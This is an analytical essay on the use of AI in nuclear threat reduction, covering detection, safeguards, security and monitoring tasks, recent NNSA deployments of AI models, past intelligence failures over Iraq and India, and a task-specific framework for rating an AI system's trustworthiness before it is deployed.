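# AI in nuclear threat reduction and the evidence of trustworthiness needed before deployment

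## What nuclear threat reduction is and where AI enters it

Nuclear threat reduction is work to prevent the spread, theft, testing or use of nuclear weapons and the materials that go into them. It includes finding governments' secret weapons programmes, guarding nuclear material, and checking that states comply with their treaties. Inspectors, physicists and intelligence analysts do this work at national laboratories, intelligence agencies and international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the United States, much of it is done by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency of the Department of Energy that also maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

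Most of these tasks require someone to draw a conclusion from partial signals, and AI is attractive because satellites and sensors now produce more of those signals than people can examine. Laboratories have used pattern-recognition software on such data for years, and since 2025 NNSA's laboratories have also run commercial language models on a classified computer. A wrong conclusion can set off a military or diplomatic crisis, so the evidence that a system is fit for its task matters, and that evidence depends on the task.

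### The branches of the work

Proliferation detection is the search for weapons programmes that a state has not declared. An analyst might compare last year's satellite images of an industrial site with this year's, looking for the power lines, cooling equipment and fences that would suggest a uranium enrichment plant. Other analysts read shipping and trade records for parts that a weapons programme would need. AI was involved in one failure of this second task, in which US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel over a mistaken report of nuclear weapons components, according to a CNN account carried by The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

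Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons renounce them, gain access to civilian nuclear technology and accept verification, while the nuclear-armed parties agree to work towards disarmament. Inspectors concentrate on material because only two isotopes of two elements are suitable for the core of a bomb, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can therefore set a "significant quantity" for each: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a fuel plant, an inspector weighs and measures a sample of containers and compares the results with the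 operator's ledger. Any gap too large to be measurement error needs an explanation.

Nuclear security protects material and facilities against theft, sabotage and insiders. For example, a detector at a plant gate records the energies of gamma rays from each passing vehicle. Most of the relevant isotopes, including those of plutonium, emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the resulting spectrum helps identify the source. When the alarm sounds, a guard has to decide whether the source is stolen plutonium, a load of naturally radioactive ceramic tiles or a driver who had a medical scan the day before.

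Explosion monitoring is the search for nuclear tests, using networks of seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound sensors and air samplers that run continuously. An analyst has to decide whether a given tremor came from an earthquake, a mining blast or a bomb. The cause can remain uncertain even after a detection. Panda recalls that American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in 1949, and that analysts still disagreed over whether the samples came from a weapon or a man-made accident. President Truman appears to have had doubts well past that year.

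Arms control verification checks that states stay within the limits they have agreed to. Its hardest task is to confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design, so inspectors cannot measure everything about it. This branch of threat reduction currently has much less to verify because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor in place.

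Interest in AI for these branches is now fairly widespread, though much of it is still exploratory. The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* announces a webinar on 22 October 2026 about tools that AI "may offer" for analysing proliferation risks, informing safeguards, and monitoring materials and facilities. The webinar is also due to cover the risks of relying on AI.

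### Weapons design and command and control

Two neighbouring fields fall outside nuclear threat reduction. Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and communications through which a leader receives warning of an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Weapons design and production is the work of making and maintaining warheads. Public argument about "AI and nuclear weapons" is mostly about command and control, especially whether software might ever take part in a launch decision.

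In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, held a roundtable where more than 60 specialists sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups: research and development, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, diagnostics and maintenance, force management, and force direction. They thought the risks were comparatively low in research and development and potentially extreme in decision support. The Federation then recommended starting with bounded applications such as maintenance, imagery triage, anomaly detection and some kinds of verification support. Several of those are threat reduction tasks. The ranking summarizes expert opinion and compares these tasks with launch decisions, which are far riskier, so it does not show that imagery triage is safe to hand over to AI.

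In the War on the Rocks article *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, separates the design and building of warheads, where he thinks AI "can be used virtuously", from decisions on their use, which belong to the President alone. Under this division, AI may support threat reduction as well as weapons design.

Nuclear weapons work and threat reduction also share an agency, a budget and machines. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, began with an executive order in November 2025. A week later, NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud providers and universities for ideas on "transformational" AI, and said its part in the mission was both to accelerate nuclear weapons development and to enhance nonproliferation. The request covered classified AI development, data curation, model building and partnerships, all of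 which could serve either purpose. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported that NNSA's Weapons Activities Office funded one of the first steps, a $10 million classified-cloud trial with Amazon Web Services (AWS) that was part of a $30 million contract.

Much threat reduction work is secret partly because it relies on the same physics as weapons work. To recognise a foreign weapons programme, an analyst has to know what a weapons programme needs, and the people who know that best work at the laboratories that design American warheads. A model trained to identify a warhead from its radiation may also contain information about how to build one.

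The overlap can mislead anyone judging an AI system. A model may prove useful to warhead scientists who have decades of measurements to check it against, but that record is little evidence of how the same model, on the same computer, would handle an ambiguous shipping manifest.

The Federation's report also warns about drift from support tasks into more sensitive ones. It proposes "firebreaks", which would require new review, testing and authorisation before a tool introduced for one function takes on a riskier one. Situation monitoring shows why these are needed, because that group of tasks includes both ordinary analysis of sensor data and early warning of a missile launch.

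### Narrow models and general-purpose models

Panda defines narrow AI as machine-learning systems built for well-defined tasks. In threat reduction these are mostly classifiers. One identifies an isotope from a gamma-ray spectrum, another labels a seismic trace as an earthquake or an explosion, and a third flags the satellite images that an analyst should look at first. Because the possible answers are fixed in advance, it is fairly clear what would count as a mistake.

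A general-purpose model is a large model, usually a language model, that people can use for many tasks it was not specifically built for. It can read a thousand pages of inspection reports, summarise them and answer questions about them. With access to tools, it can also search a database, run a calculation, draft a report and pass it on. Participants in the Federation's roundtable called such models "spiky" because they do very well on some tasks and unexpectedly badly on others that look similar.

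Assessments of either kind repeatedly use a few terms from machine learning. Training data are the examples from which a system learns, such as thousands of spectra, each labelled with the correct isotope. Test data are examples that developers keep out of training so that they can estimate how well the system will do on new cases. If test examples leak into the training data, the estimate will be too favourable.

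A false alarm is an alert when no threat is present, and a miss is a threat that goes undetected. Suppose developers test a gate classifier on 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which carry plutonium. The classifier detects 45 of them, a miss rate of 10 per cent. It also raises an alarm for 19 of the 950 harmless vehicles, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. Its overall accuracy of 97.6 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a broken detector that never raised an alarm would score 95 per cent on the same test.

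Reducing one of the two kinds of error increases the other. A classifier of this sort normally produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the alarm goes off. Lowering the threshold catches more plutonium but also stops more harmless drivers. Deciding how far to lower it requires judging which error is worse, which cannot be determined from the test data.

Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 vehicles an 80 per cent chance of carrying plutonium, about 80 of them will be carrying it. Calibration alone is not enough for deciding which vehicles to search. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles carry plutonium, a classifier that gives every vehicle a 5 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish the 50 from the rest.

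Language models can make both misses and false alarms, but these errors take more work to find. A summary that leaves out the one suspicious shipment is a miss, and an answer that invents a weapons component is a false alarm. Someone who knows the documents has to read the model's output to find either error. Outside users also rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained.

Commercial language models were presumably not trained on the specialised data of the weapons laboratories. The three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have built a prototype language model, partly because commercial ones "often fall short" on questions about the mission of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), as the project's lead says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. They used federated learning, in which each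 laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Software averages the three sets of weights and returns the result for another round of training, so the documents never leave their site. The article, written by a Sandia employee, reports that the training worked. It gives no figures on how often the model answers correctly, and the researchers still have to ensure that the model does not memorise or reproduce the data.

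### The deployments on record

The best-documented use of a commercial general-purpose model at the weapons laboratories began with an agreement of 30 January 2025. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another of its o-series models, which reason through intermediate steps before they answer, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories would use it. OpenAI listed six uses, including disease treatment, energy, basic physics and the detection of biological and cyber threats. It separately described nuclear security work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials worldwide, and called this use "highly consequential". It promised selective review of use cases, with advice from its researchers with security clearances, but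 gave no example of a case that would pass or fail.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added on the same day that Venado would move to a classified network. The laboratory's own list of examples included the same six uses and no nuclear work.

By 28 August 2025, OpenAI's models were running on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named the model as o3, while NNSA (2025), publishing nearly the same text, said only "o-series". Both gave two specific purposes, the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats, and mentioned other pressing research areas. Plutonium ageing affects whether old warheads will still work, and the trade newsletter Defense Daily, in *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*, accordingly described the project as research for the nuclear stockpile. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with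 the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, confirmed the deployment and announced a memorandum with the department that sets up information sharing and leaves projects to later agreements.

Anthropic also works with NNSA, and Amazon supplies the newest infrastructure. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, built with Amazon Web Services (AWS), for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, and Secret is the classification level. NNSA said the cloud supports product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analytics, and listed "design and production agencies" as users. The cloud will also host the agency's first Genesis Mission workloads.

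NNSA called this the first cloud environment to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data. The claim cannot mean that this was NNSA's first classified cloud, because Sandia Lab News (2025) had already reported an award for a team that put a Microsoft Azure Secret cloud on the national security network. An authorisation of this type means officials have accepted that the environment protects the information inside it. It does not certify that a model running there gives correct answers, and NNSA's announcement does not address that question.

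Late 2026 therefore differs from early 2025 mainly in capacity and pace. NNSA has a classified cloud that can connect its scattered sites, and a national programme is pushing the agency to use it for AI work. Williams has said the agency can no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Everyday uses are spreading too. FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts* lists synchronising data, finding clusters in it, generating analysis and taking over some emergency operations. The emergency work may involve threat reduction, but the Energy Department mostly describes how it saves programmers' time.

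The public record gives outsiders little of what they would need to judge any of this. In their statements on Venado, OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA do not name any specific task in proliferation detection, safeguards or treaty verification, and they publish no test results or error rates for nuclear work. OpenAI has not said which use cases its reviewers rejected, if any. There also seems to have been no public update since December 2025 on which models Venado runs. Some of this silence is probably unavoidable, because a list of tasks would show proliferators where analysts are looking. The published statements are consistent with the models already doing important nonproliferation work or doing almost none.

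## Why errors in this work are treated as high-stakes

Software companies often release products with faults and fix them after users report them. The case for asking more of AI in nuclear threat reduction is that this approach may not work there, for four reasons. False alarms and misses can both do grave damage that is hard to reverse. Real cases are too few for ordinary testing. The state or group under observation may try to deceive its observers. And the people who act on a finding often cannot check it themselves. Where all four hold, an error may be discovered only after it has done harm, so evidence that a system works is needed before anyone relies on it.

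The case for treating errors as high-stakes rests more on particular tasks than on the nuclear field as a whole. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025), a framework for reporting how thoroughly developers have examined a system, starts from the idea that trust depends on risk. It gives the example of a nonproliferation analyst, whose needs differ from those of a curious student. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) likewise cites the high risk of nuclear decisions as a reason to test language models on them. But 76 of its 151 scenarios concern escalation, and judging escalation is quite different from reading a spectrum or a shipping record. Two failures by human analysts, both examined by official inquiries, are better evidence of what errors in threat reduction can do.

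### A false alarm: Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and said the country could probably have a weapon within the decade. A US-led coalition invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded that it had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The presidential WMD Commission (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

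The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces the error about Iraq's nuclear programme mainly to the analysis of aluminium tubes. Reports in 2001 showed that Iraq was trying to buy the tubes, and US intelligence agencies obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for 81-millimetre rockets, and the IAEA agreed.

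The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were a poor choice for centrifuge rotors. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with them to produce enough uranium for one device a year, and the Energy Department thought it highly unlikely that any state would choose that route. But the Army's specialists in conventional weapons told other agencies that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. Their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

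A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied its own. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The commission therefore treated the error as a failure of analysis, judging that the question of the tubes was largely technical and that the critical facts were "known or knowable" at the time.

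The harm the estimate did is harder to establish, because, as Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out, its influence on administration officials remains unclear. Vice President Cheney had said that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons before the estimate was finished, and Congress, not the administration, had requested it. The case shows that a false alarm can give official support to a decision that no later correction will undo, though it does not show that the false alarm caused the war.

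### A miss: India in 1998

In May 1998, India tested nuclear weapons at its Pokhran range without any warning from US intelligence. Pakistan followed with tests later that month, and the US Senate's *Crisis in South Asia* hearings covered both countries' tests. CIA director George Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to investigate the failure to warn. Jeremiah's report was classified, and officials released only its tone and general content, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998). Tenet accepted the report's criticism, saying "We did not get it right" in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998).

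Jeremiah said publicly that analysts and policymakers had both assumed India's new government would behave as a Western one might and quietly drop a campaign promise once in office. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* also blames both groups. One analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. When the inquiry had ten analysts review the old material for about five days, they pieced together signs that something might be going on, although similar activity had come and gone at the site for years.

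The damage from this miss is also open to dispute. Jeremiah noted that no one died, and he doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests. He did believe that the United States had probably averted an Indian test in 1995 or 1996 after detecting preparations. Because it missed the preparations in 1998, it had no chance to try again.

Each kind of error can also lead to the other. In November 1990, US agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a programme far larger than any intelligence service had supposed. According to the WMD Commission, fear of another such surprise shaped the analysis in 2002. In effect, analysts had responded to a missed threat by lowering their threshold for raising an alarm.

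### Rare cases, deception and findings that users cannot check

Confirmed weapons programmes and secret tests are few, and they differ from one another. Data on them are sparse and scattered across sources, places and years, according to Sheffield's slides for NNSA, *Opportunities and Challenges for AI-Enhanced Decision Making in Nuclear Proliferation Detection*. If real threats are rare enough, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms.

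Researchers often fill the gap with simulation. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes models that estimate the size of nuclear tests below the equivalent of one ton of TNT from the gamma rays given off by the debris. The models were trained on 66 million simulated spectra. The paper mentions measurements from real tests only as data that might become available, perhaps in small quantity. Good results on simulated spectra show that a model has learned the simulation, but no number of simulated spectra can show whether the debris from a real test would look the same.

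Deception weakens the evidence further, because a system that detected past preparations may miss later ones. Clark (2021) describes how India hid its preparations at Pokhran in 1998. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to where it had been parked by dawn. They covered the shafts with camouflage netting and the cables with sand and local plants, so that each day's satellite image would look much like the last. India had also learned from 1995, when American diplomats confronted it with what US intelligence had seen. A classifier that correctly flagged the 1995 preparations could have failed in 1998, partly because the earlier detection had helped India learn what to hide.

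Expecting deception can mislead analysts too. In 2002, the CIA and the Army's specialists described the rocket explanation for the tubes as a cover story, so analysts began to treat evidence against the centrifuge theory as support for it. The WMD Commission wrote that analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove. A system trained to be suspicious could make the same mistake. To reveal it, a test would need to include innocent activity that looks suspicious as well as concealed weapons programmes.

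The last premise is that the people who receive the finding cannot check it themselves. A minister cannot judge whether the wall of a tube is too thick for a centrifuge. The CIA did tell senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but knowing about the dispute did not equip them to settle it. The 2002 estimate also did not explain how thin the evidence was. The short articles in the President's daily briefing left little room for doubt, and a series of them could seem to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

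Language models could make this worse. One expert raised the possibility with Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and other catastrophic threats. A president who receives a detailed, polished report might assume that subordinates had already applied their judgment to it, even though a model had produced it in moments. The expert was talking about decisions under nuclear attack, but the same could happen with a report on a suspect factory.

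### What fifteen laboratory experts thought

The people who would use these systems disagree about where AI belongs. In 2025, NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security, which works with foreign partners to prevent theft and sabotage, set up a task force to find out where to focus its AI work. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports the results. Fifteen national laboratory experts answered a questionnaire, some individually and others in groups. Their backgrounds included guarding sites, cyber security, transport, insider threats, nuclear engineering and AI development. The task force then held two discussions with them in August 2025.

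A majority prioritized physical security monitoring, which includes video surveillance, perimeter intrusion detection and alarm assessment. Cybersecurity received similar support. Many also gave high priority to detecting insider threats, which several called their top concern. They thought badge records and closed-circuit television were not enough, and cited the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium.

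Experts disagreed about language models. Several saw promise in using them to process documents, such as summarising regulations or incident reports. Others suggested using them to write exercise scenarios, search logs and emails for signs of an insider, or give staff quick access to procedures. One imagined operators talking to the whole plant. Another wrote, "I see no clear use case for LLMs at this point." Several worried about models inventing information in security work, and one wanted them "benchmarked for INS missions" (INS is the sponsoring office) before use.

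The report gives no vote counts, so readers cannot tell how many experts held each view or how much the group answers affected the balance. The contributors named in its acknowledgements come from Oak Ridge, Sandia, Idaho and Savannah River, and none are from Los Alamos, where OpenAI's models run. The experts were asked about nuclear security, so their ranking is little guide to safeguards or the search for secret weapons programmes.

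The experts' proposals for measuring success are also a little worrying. The report lists savings in staff hours, faster detection and response, greater efficiency and lower training costs, but none of these measures shows how many intruders a system misses. One expert who had tested commercial video software did stress the need to compare correct detections with false ones. Without that comparison, a site could make its detectors less sensitive and record the drop in false alarms as an improvement.

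### Three tasks of rising consequence

The experts thought that near-term uses of language models might be more practical inside the office, such as writing training scenarios. Suppose an instructor asks a model for a tabletop exercise in which an employee helps thieves steal material. The model might invent an impossible door or give the guards the wrong equipment, but an instructor who knows the site can spot and delete these errors before the exercise. Nobody is trying to deceive the model, and the office can generate and review as many scenarios as it likes. A run of poor scenarios could still prepare guards for the wrong attack, and a realistic one could help an attacker if it leaked. But the argument for requiring exceptional evidence is weak here, and competent review and sensible handling of the documents would probably be enough.

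When a sensor on a perimeter fence trips, software examines the video and tells an operator whether the cause was a person, an animal or the wind. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a guard's time, but a missed intruder could reach the nuclear material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes access to material as the main bottleneck for a non-state group that wants to build a crude bomb. The highest protection category starts at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity. An attacker might also study the alarm assessment system, or use an AI model to help disable it.

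However, a site can test this system far more easily than it can test a detector of secret weapons programmes. Staff can climb the fence in rain, fog and darkness, as often as the budget allows. The expert who tested video software had used simulated intrusions like these. Such trials measure the rates of both kinds of error, but they do not reproduce a determined attacker, who may try something the testers never thought of. If the software fails, locks, walls and guards remain. The evidence required is considerable, but most sites could collect it.

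All four premises apply when AI supports an accusation that a state has diverted nuclear material. For example, a system might combine a gap in a fuel plant's accounts with satellite images and trade records, and conclude that plutonium has gone to a weapons programme. If that conclusion is wrong, the state may face sanctions or an attack, and may expel its inspectors in protest. The state will also struggle to prove its innocence. By 2002, according to the WMD Commission, analysts were in effect requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. If the system overlooks a real diversion, there may be no proof of it until the state tests a nuclear weapon.

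Testers cannot simulate a government diverting nuclear material as realistically as they can simulate someone climbing a fence. The accused state controls the site and much of the data. The governments deciding how to respond may never see the evidence, especially if it came from secret sources. The fact that a language model excels at writing training scenarios is therefore very little reason to trust it to detect diversion, even if it could attempt both tasks.

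### Objections

Errors can have serious consequences even if AI only advises, a limit that defenders of early use can cite as a safeguard. The fifteen experts described AI in nuclear security as a source of insights for human decision-makers, with no autonomous operations. Advice lowers the stakes when the person receiving it has the original evidence and time to examine it, but automation bias can weaken human review even when the evidence is available. The 2002 estimate was only advice, as was the mistaken report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Some advice also amounts to a decision. If software ranks 10,000 satellite images and analysts open only the top 200, they have in practice ruled out the other 9,800 on the basis of the ranking alone.

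Delay also carries risks. Jeremiah found in 1998 that the United States was collecting far more imagery than its analysts could examine, and he asked for better tools to help them. Sheffield writes that early signs of a weapons programme give governments more options for intervening, and that analysts and decision-makers "will not wait for your tech". If a useful system spends five years in testing, analysts may miss signs during that time that it would have helped them notice.

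The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study gives the fullest account of the benefits that might be lost by delaying deployment. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists and reported the range of their views without claiming a consensus. The interviewees hoped that combining data from many sensors would make warnings of attack more reliable, and that better monitoring would allow new kinds of arms control. The study also suggests that digital models of nuclear facilities could help inspectors watch the routes by which material might leave.

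Its most concrete example is a project that the Initiative ran with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, in 2019 and 2020. The researchers applied machine learning to public trade data to look for illicit nuclear commerce. Automated data preparation saved hundreds of analyst hours and identified twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. The methods helped find 50 new leads in a set of more than 4 million records.

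These savings are real, but the study does not report how many of the leads proved sound. Twice as many suspects could mean better detection, more false alarms or some of each. The project makes a good case for using AI early to suggest where analysts should look, provided they check each lead before anyone acts on it. It gives much weaker support for using the same output in an accusation. The harm caused by delay is a reason to gather evidence quickly and to start with tasks where mistakes are recoverable, perhaps through phased deployment, but it is not evidence that a particular system works.

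Unaided analysts also make mistakes. The Iraq and India failures were human, and it would be unreasonable to reject a system for errors that people make more often. A fair evaluation would compare analysts who use the system with analysts who don't, working on the same cases. One of the fifteen experts proposed a similar test, using scenarios that compare AI with people to find where it helps or hinders security.

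Such a comparison requires an error rate for the analysts. The inquiries do not provide one because they examined famous failures, which reveal little about how often analysts are right. An average error rate also would not show whether agencies tend to make the same mistakes. In 2002, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly disagreed with the CIA about the tubes. If every agency had relied on the same model, that disagreement might never have arisen.

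As a partial remedy, Shaw and colleagues suggest that early-warning systems combine the outputs of several distinct models by a vote. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but much less if they share training data or assumptions, as the intelligence agencies shared assumptions about Iraq. At the meeting to coordinate the 2002 estimate, the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for satellite imagery sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, so a majority vote would have concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges.

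## Trustworthiness for a stated task

In 2002, most US intelligence agencies trusted the finding that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, but that trust was not justified. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on an output. Trustworthiness is the set of system properties that justify this reliance for a particular task. A survey showing that analysts like a tool, or use it every day, measures only trust.

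Researchers call a good match between people's trust in a system and its trustworthiness "trust calibration", a term that *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits to Lee and See. It is separate from the calibration of a system's stated confidence. People who trust a system too much will over-rely on it, and those who trust it too little will not use it. An analyst who ignores a sound warning about a test site causes a miss, just as a faulty detector does.

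People can trust a model the right amount overall and still accept the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and two analysts each accept 80 answers. The first accepts exactly the 80 correct ones. The second accepts 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, which is what picking at random would produce on average. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones from a general readiness to accept answers. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory paper, proposes using it to compare trust with trustworthiness when people use language models in nuclear power.

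Less is known about how national security analysts decide what to accept. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) describes a plan to interview analysts about the uncertainty in their jobs and show them model outputs that express uncertainty. NNSA's nonproliferation research office funded the work.

Performance, or how well a system does a measured task, is only one part of trustworthiness. A model might answer 95 per cent of test questions correctly and still be a poor basis for an accusation. The analyst may be unable to trace an answer to a document, an outsider may be able to read the questions, or accuracy may drop when someone words a question differently.

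### The target task and the user

In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Scott Steinmetz of Sandia and eight co-authors from Sandia and Los Alamos rate AI systems task by task, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. They first identify the user task, which is what a person is trying to get done, such as deciding whether a site visit report shows a treaty violation. The AI system performs system tasks, such as summarising text or answering questions. The target task is the set of system tasks that supports the user task, and the rating applies only to the target task. An analyst who uses one model both to answer physics questions and to summarise reports may need two ratings for it.

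A rating also needs a named user, since a physicist will probably notice a wrong half-life for plutonium-239 and a diplomat may not.

Describing a job in enough detail takes work. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI approach to interpret TS* (2026) concerns language models for regulating nuclear power plants. The laboratory's researchers plan to document how a person drafts a request to amend a plant's licence and to map how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews one. They expect this to help close the gap between what models can do now and what the job requires. Few descriptions of AI for nuclear threat reduction are nearly as specific.

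### Five dimensions and four levels

The maturity model rates a system for its target task on five dimensions. At level 1, nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps a user decide how much to trust the system. The higher levels require the following.

| Dimension | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) | Level 4 (comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Known performance on at least one similar task | Systematic tests on the target task, with at least one estimate of uncertainty | Known performance on every relevant aspect; sources of uncertainty estimated with known confidence; a measure of how well users do their own task |
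| Bias and robustness quantification | A list of major possible biases; at least one measure of bias and one of robustness | Several measures of both on the target task; users know the biases and the conditions in which to use the system | Measures of all known relevant biases and forms of robustness, with estimates of the error that bias causes |
| Transparency | Users have a rough idea of how outputs arise; anecdotal study of the mechanism | Users have an approximate but faithful idea; systematic study of the mechanism, shared with them | Users have an accurate idea and know the reasons for outputs |
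| Safety and security | Some guardrails; outside parties supply protection that users cannot verify, and can see their inputs | Tested defences against misuse; trusted parties supply some protection and alone see inputs and outputs; users know the sources of the training data | Defences that withstand sophisticated misuse; trusted parties manage all known threats; controlled training data |
| Usability | A basic interface that meets some needs; training or documentation | An interface improved through usability testing; full documentation; attention to user feedback | An interface and training tailored to the user and task; continuous improvement |

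Bias here means systematic error that makes performance uneven. For example, a satellite-image classifier trained mostly on desert sites might do badly on forested ones. Robustness means that the main performance figures stay stable when the data, the model or the setting changes. Steinmetz and colleagues consider bias and robustness together because a biased model will perform inconsistently from one application to the next.

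Safety means preventing the system from causing harm, and security means protecting the system itself from harm. Safety includes guardrails, such as refusing to answer dangerous questions. Developers often test guardrails by red teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat them. Transparency means that users can understand and predict what the system does, which is harder to achieve than having it print an explanation.

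An expert familiar with the system scores each dimension separately, giving it the highest level at which the system meets every criterion. The published rule assigns "the lowest level entirely satisfied", which makes little sense if read literally, but the worked examples use the highest. The expert can also note any criteria the system meets at higher levels. One missing measurement can lower the score for a whole dimension, but a weak score on one dimension doesn't affect the other four.

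### PhaseNet and Italian earthquakes

PhaseNet is a deep-learning model that marks when the two main kinds of earthquake wave arrive in a seismometer's trace. Seismologists call this phase picking, and they need the arrival times to locate an event. In the example, an analyst wants to know whether events were earthquakes or mining explosions. The narrower target task is to pick phases for events in Italy from recorded data, using an ensemble of several PhaseNet models trained on Italian recordings. Disagreement among the models gives an estimate of uncertainty.

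The ensemble scores 3 for performance characterisation because researchers measured it on the target task and estimated the uncertainty. *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (2025) describes a framework for doing this kind of evaluation carefully. The framework groups similar seismic data before dividing them into training and test sets, then separates variation due to chance in the training process from variation due to chance in which data were sampled. When applied to PhaseNet under three training approaches, it guarded against misleading conclusions about which version was better.

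Its score for bias and robustness is only 1. Researchers had identified some sources of bias and measured bias in the data, which would have counted towards level 2, but they had not measured robustness. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest testing the effect of added noise as a first step.

Later work suggests this gap matters. Fonzetti, Bailo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Probability Thresholds and Model Training on Phase Picking Performance* that PhaseNet's performance is sensitive to its training data, and they criticise a "black-box" approach to choosing models and thresholds. Chung, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* that machine-learning catalogues list many more earthquakes than routine ones, but that researchers have not fully evaluated how well the underlying methods detect earthquakes. They estimate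 each station's chance of detecting an event and use the results to map the smallest earthquake a catalogue can reliably include in each part of central Italy. Explosion monitoring would need a similar map, because a state could hide a small test where detection is weak.

The remaining scores are 2 for transparency, 1 for safety and security, and 1 for usability. Expert users can inspect PhaseNet's weights and see how its performance varies by region, so they can form a rough idea of its behaviour through experiment. The ensemble has no guardrails, and its developers did not consider security. Its training data are public, which meets one requirement for level 3 but cannot make up for the missing protections. Using it requires programming in Python. Connecting it to SeisBench, an existing interface, would take a modest amount of work and raise usability to 2.

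These ratings would change if the task did. If an agency wanted the same ensemble to pick phases near a suspected test site in another part of the world, the Italian results would describe performance on a similar task, so the performance score would drop to 2 until someone ran new tests. The agency would also have to take security more seriously than a researcher studying Italian earthquakes, who might reasonably consider guardrails on a phase picker irrelevant.

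### ChatGPT and a nonproliferation analyst

The other example more closely reflects the current interest in general-purpose models. A hypothetical analyst reviews site visit reports to judge whether a state is keeping its nonproliferation agreements. When questions about nuclear science come up, the analyst asks ChatGPT, running GPT-4-Turbo without web access. The work requires attribution and clear explanations, and the analyst must not rely too heavily on any single answer. The target task is answering nuclear science questions.

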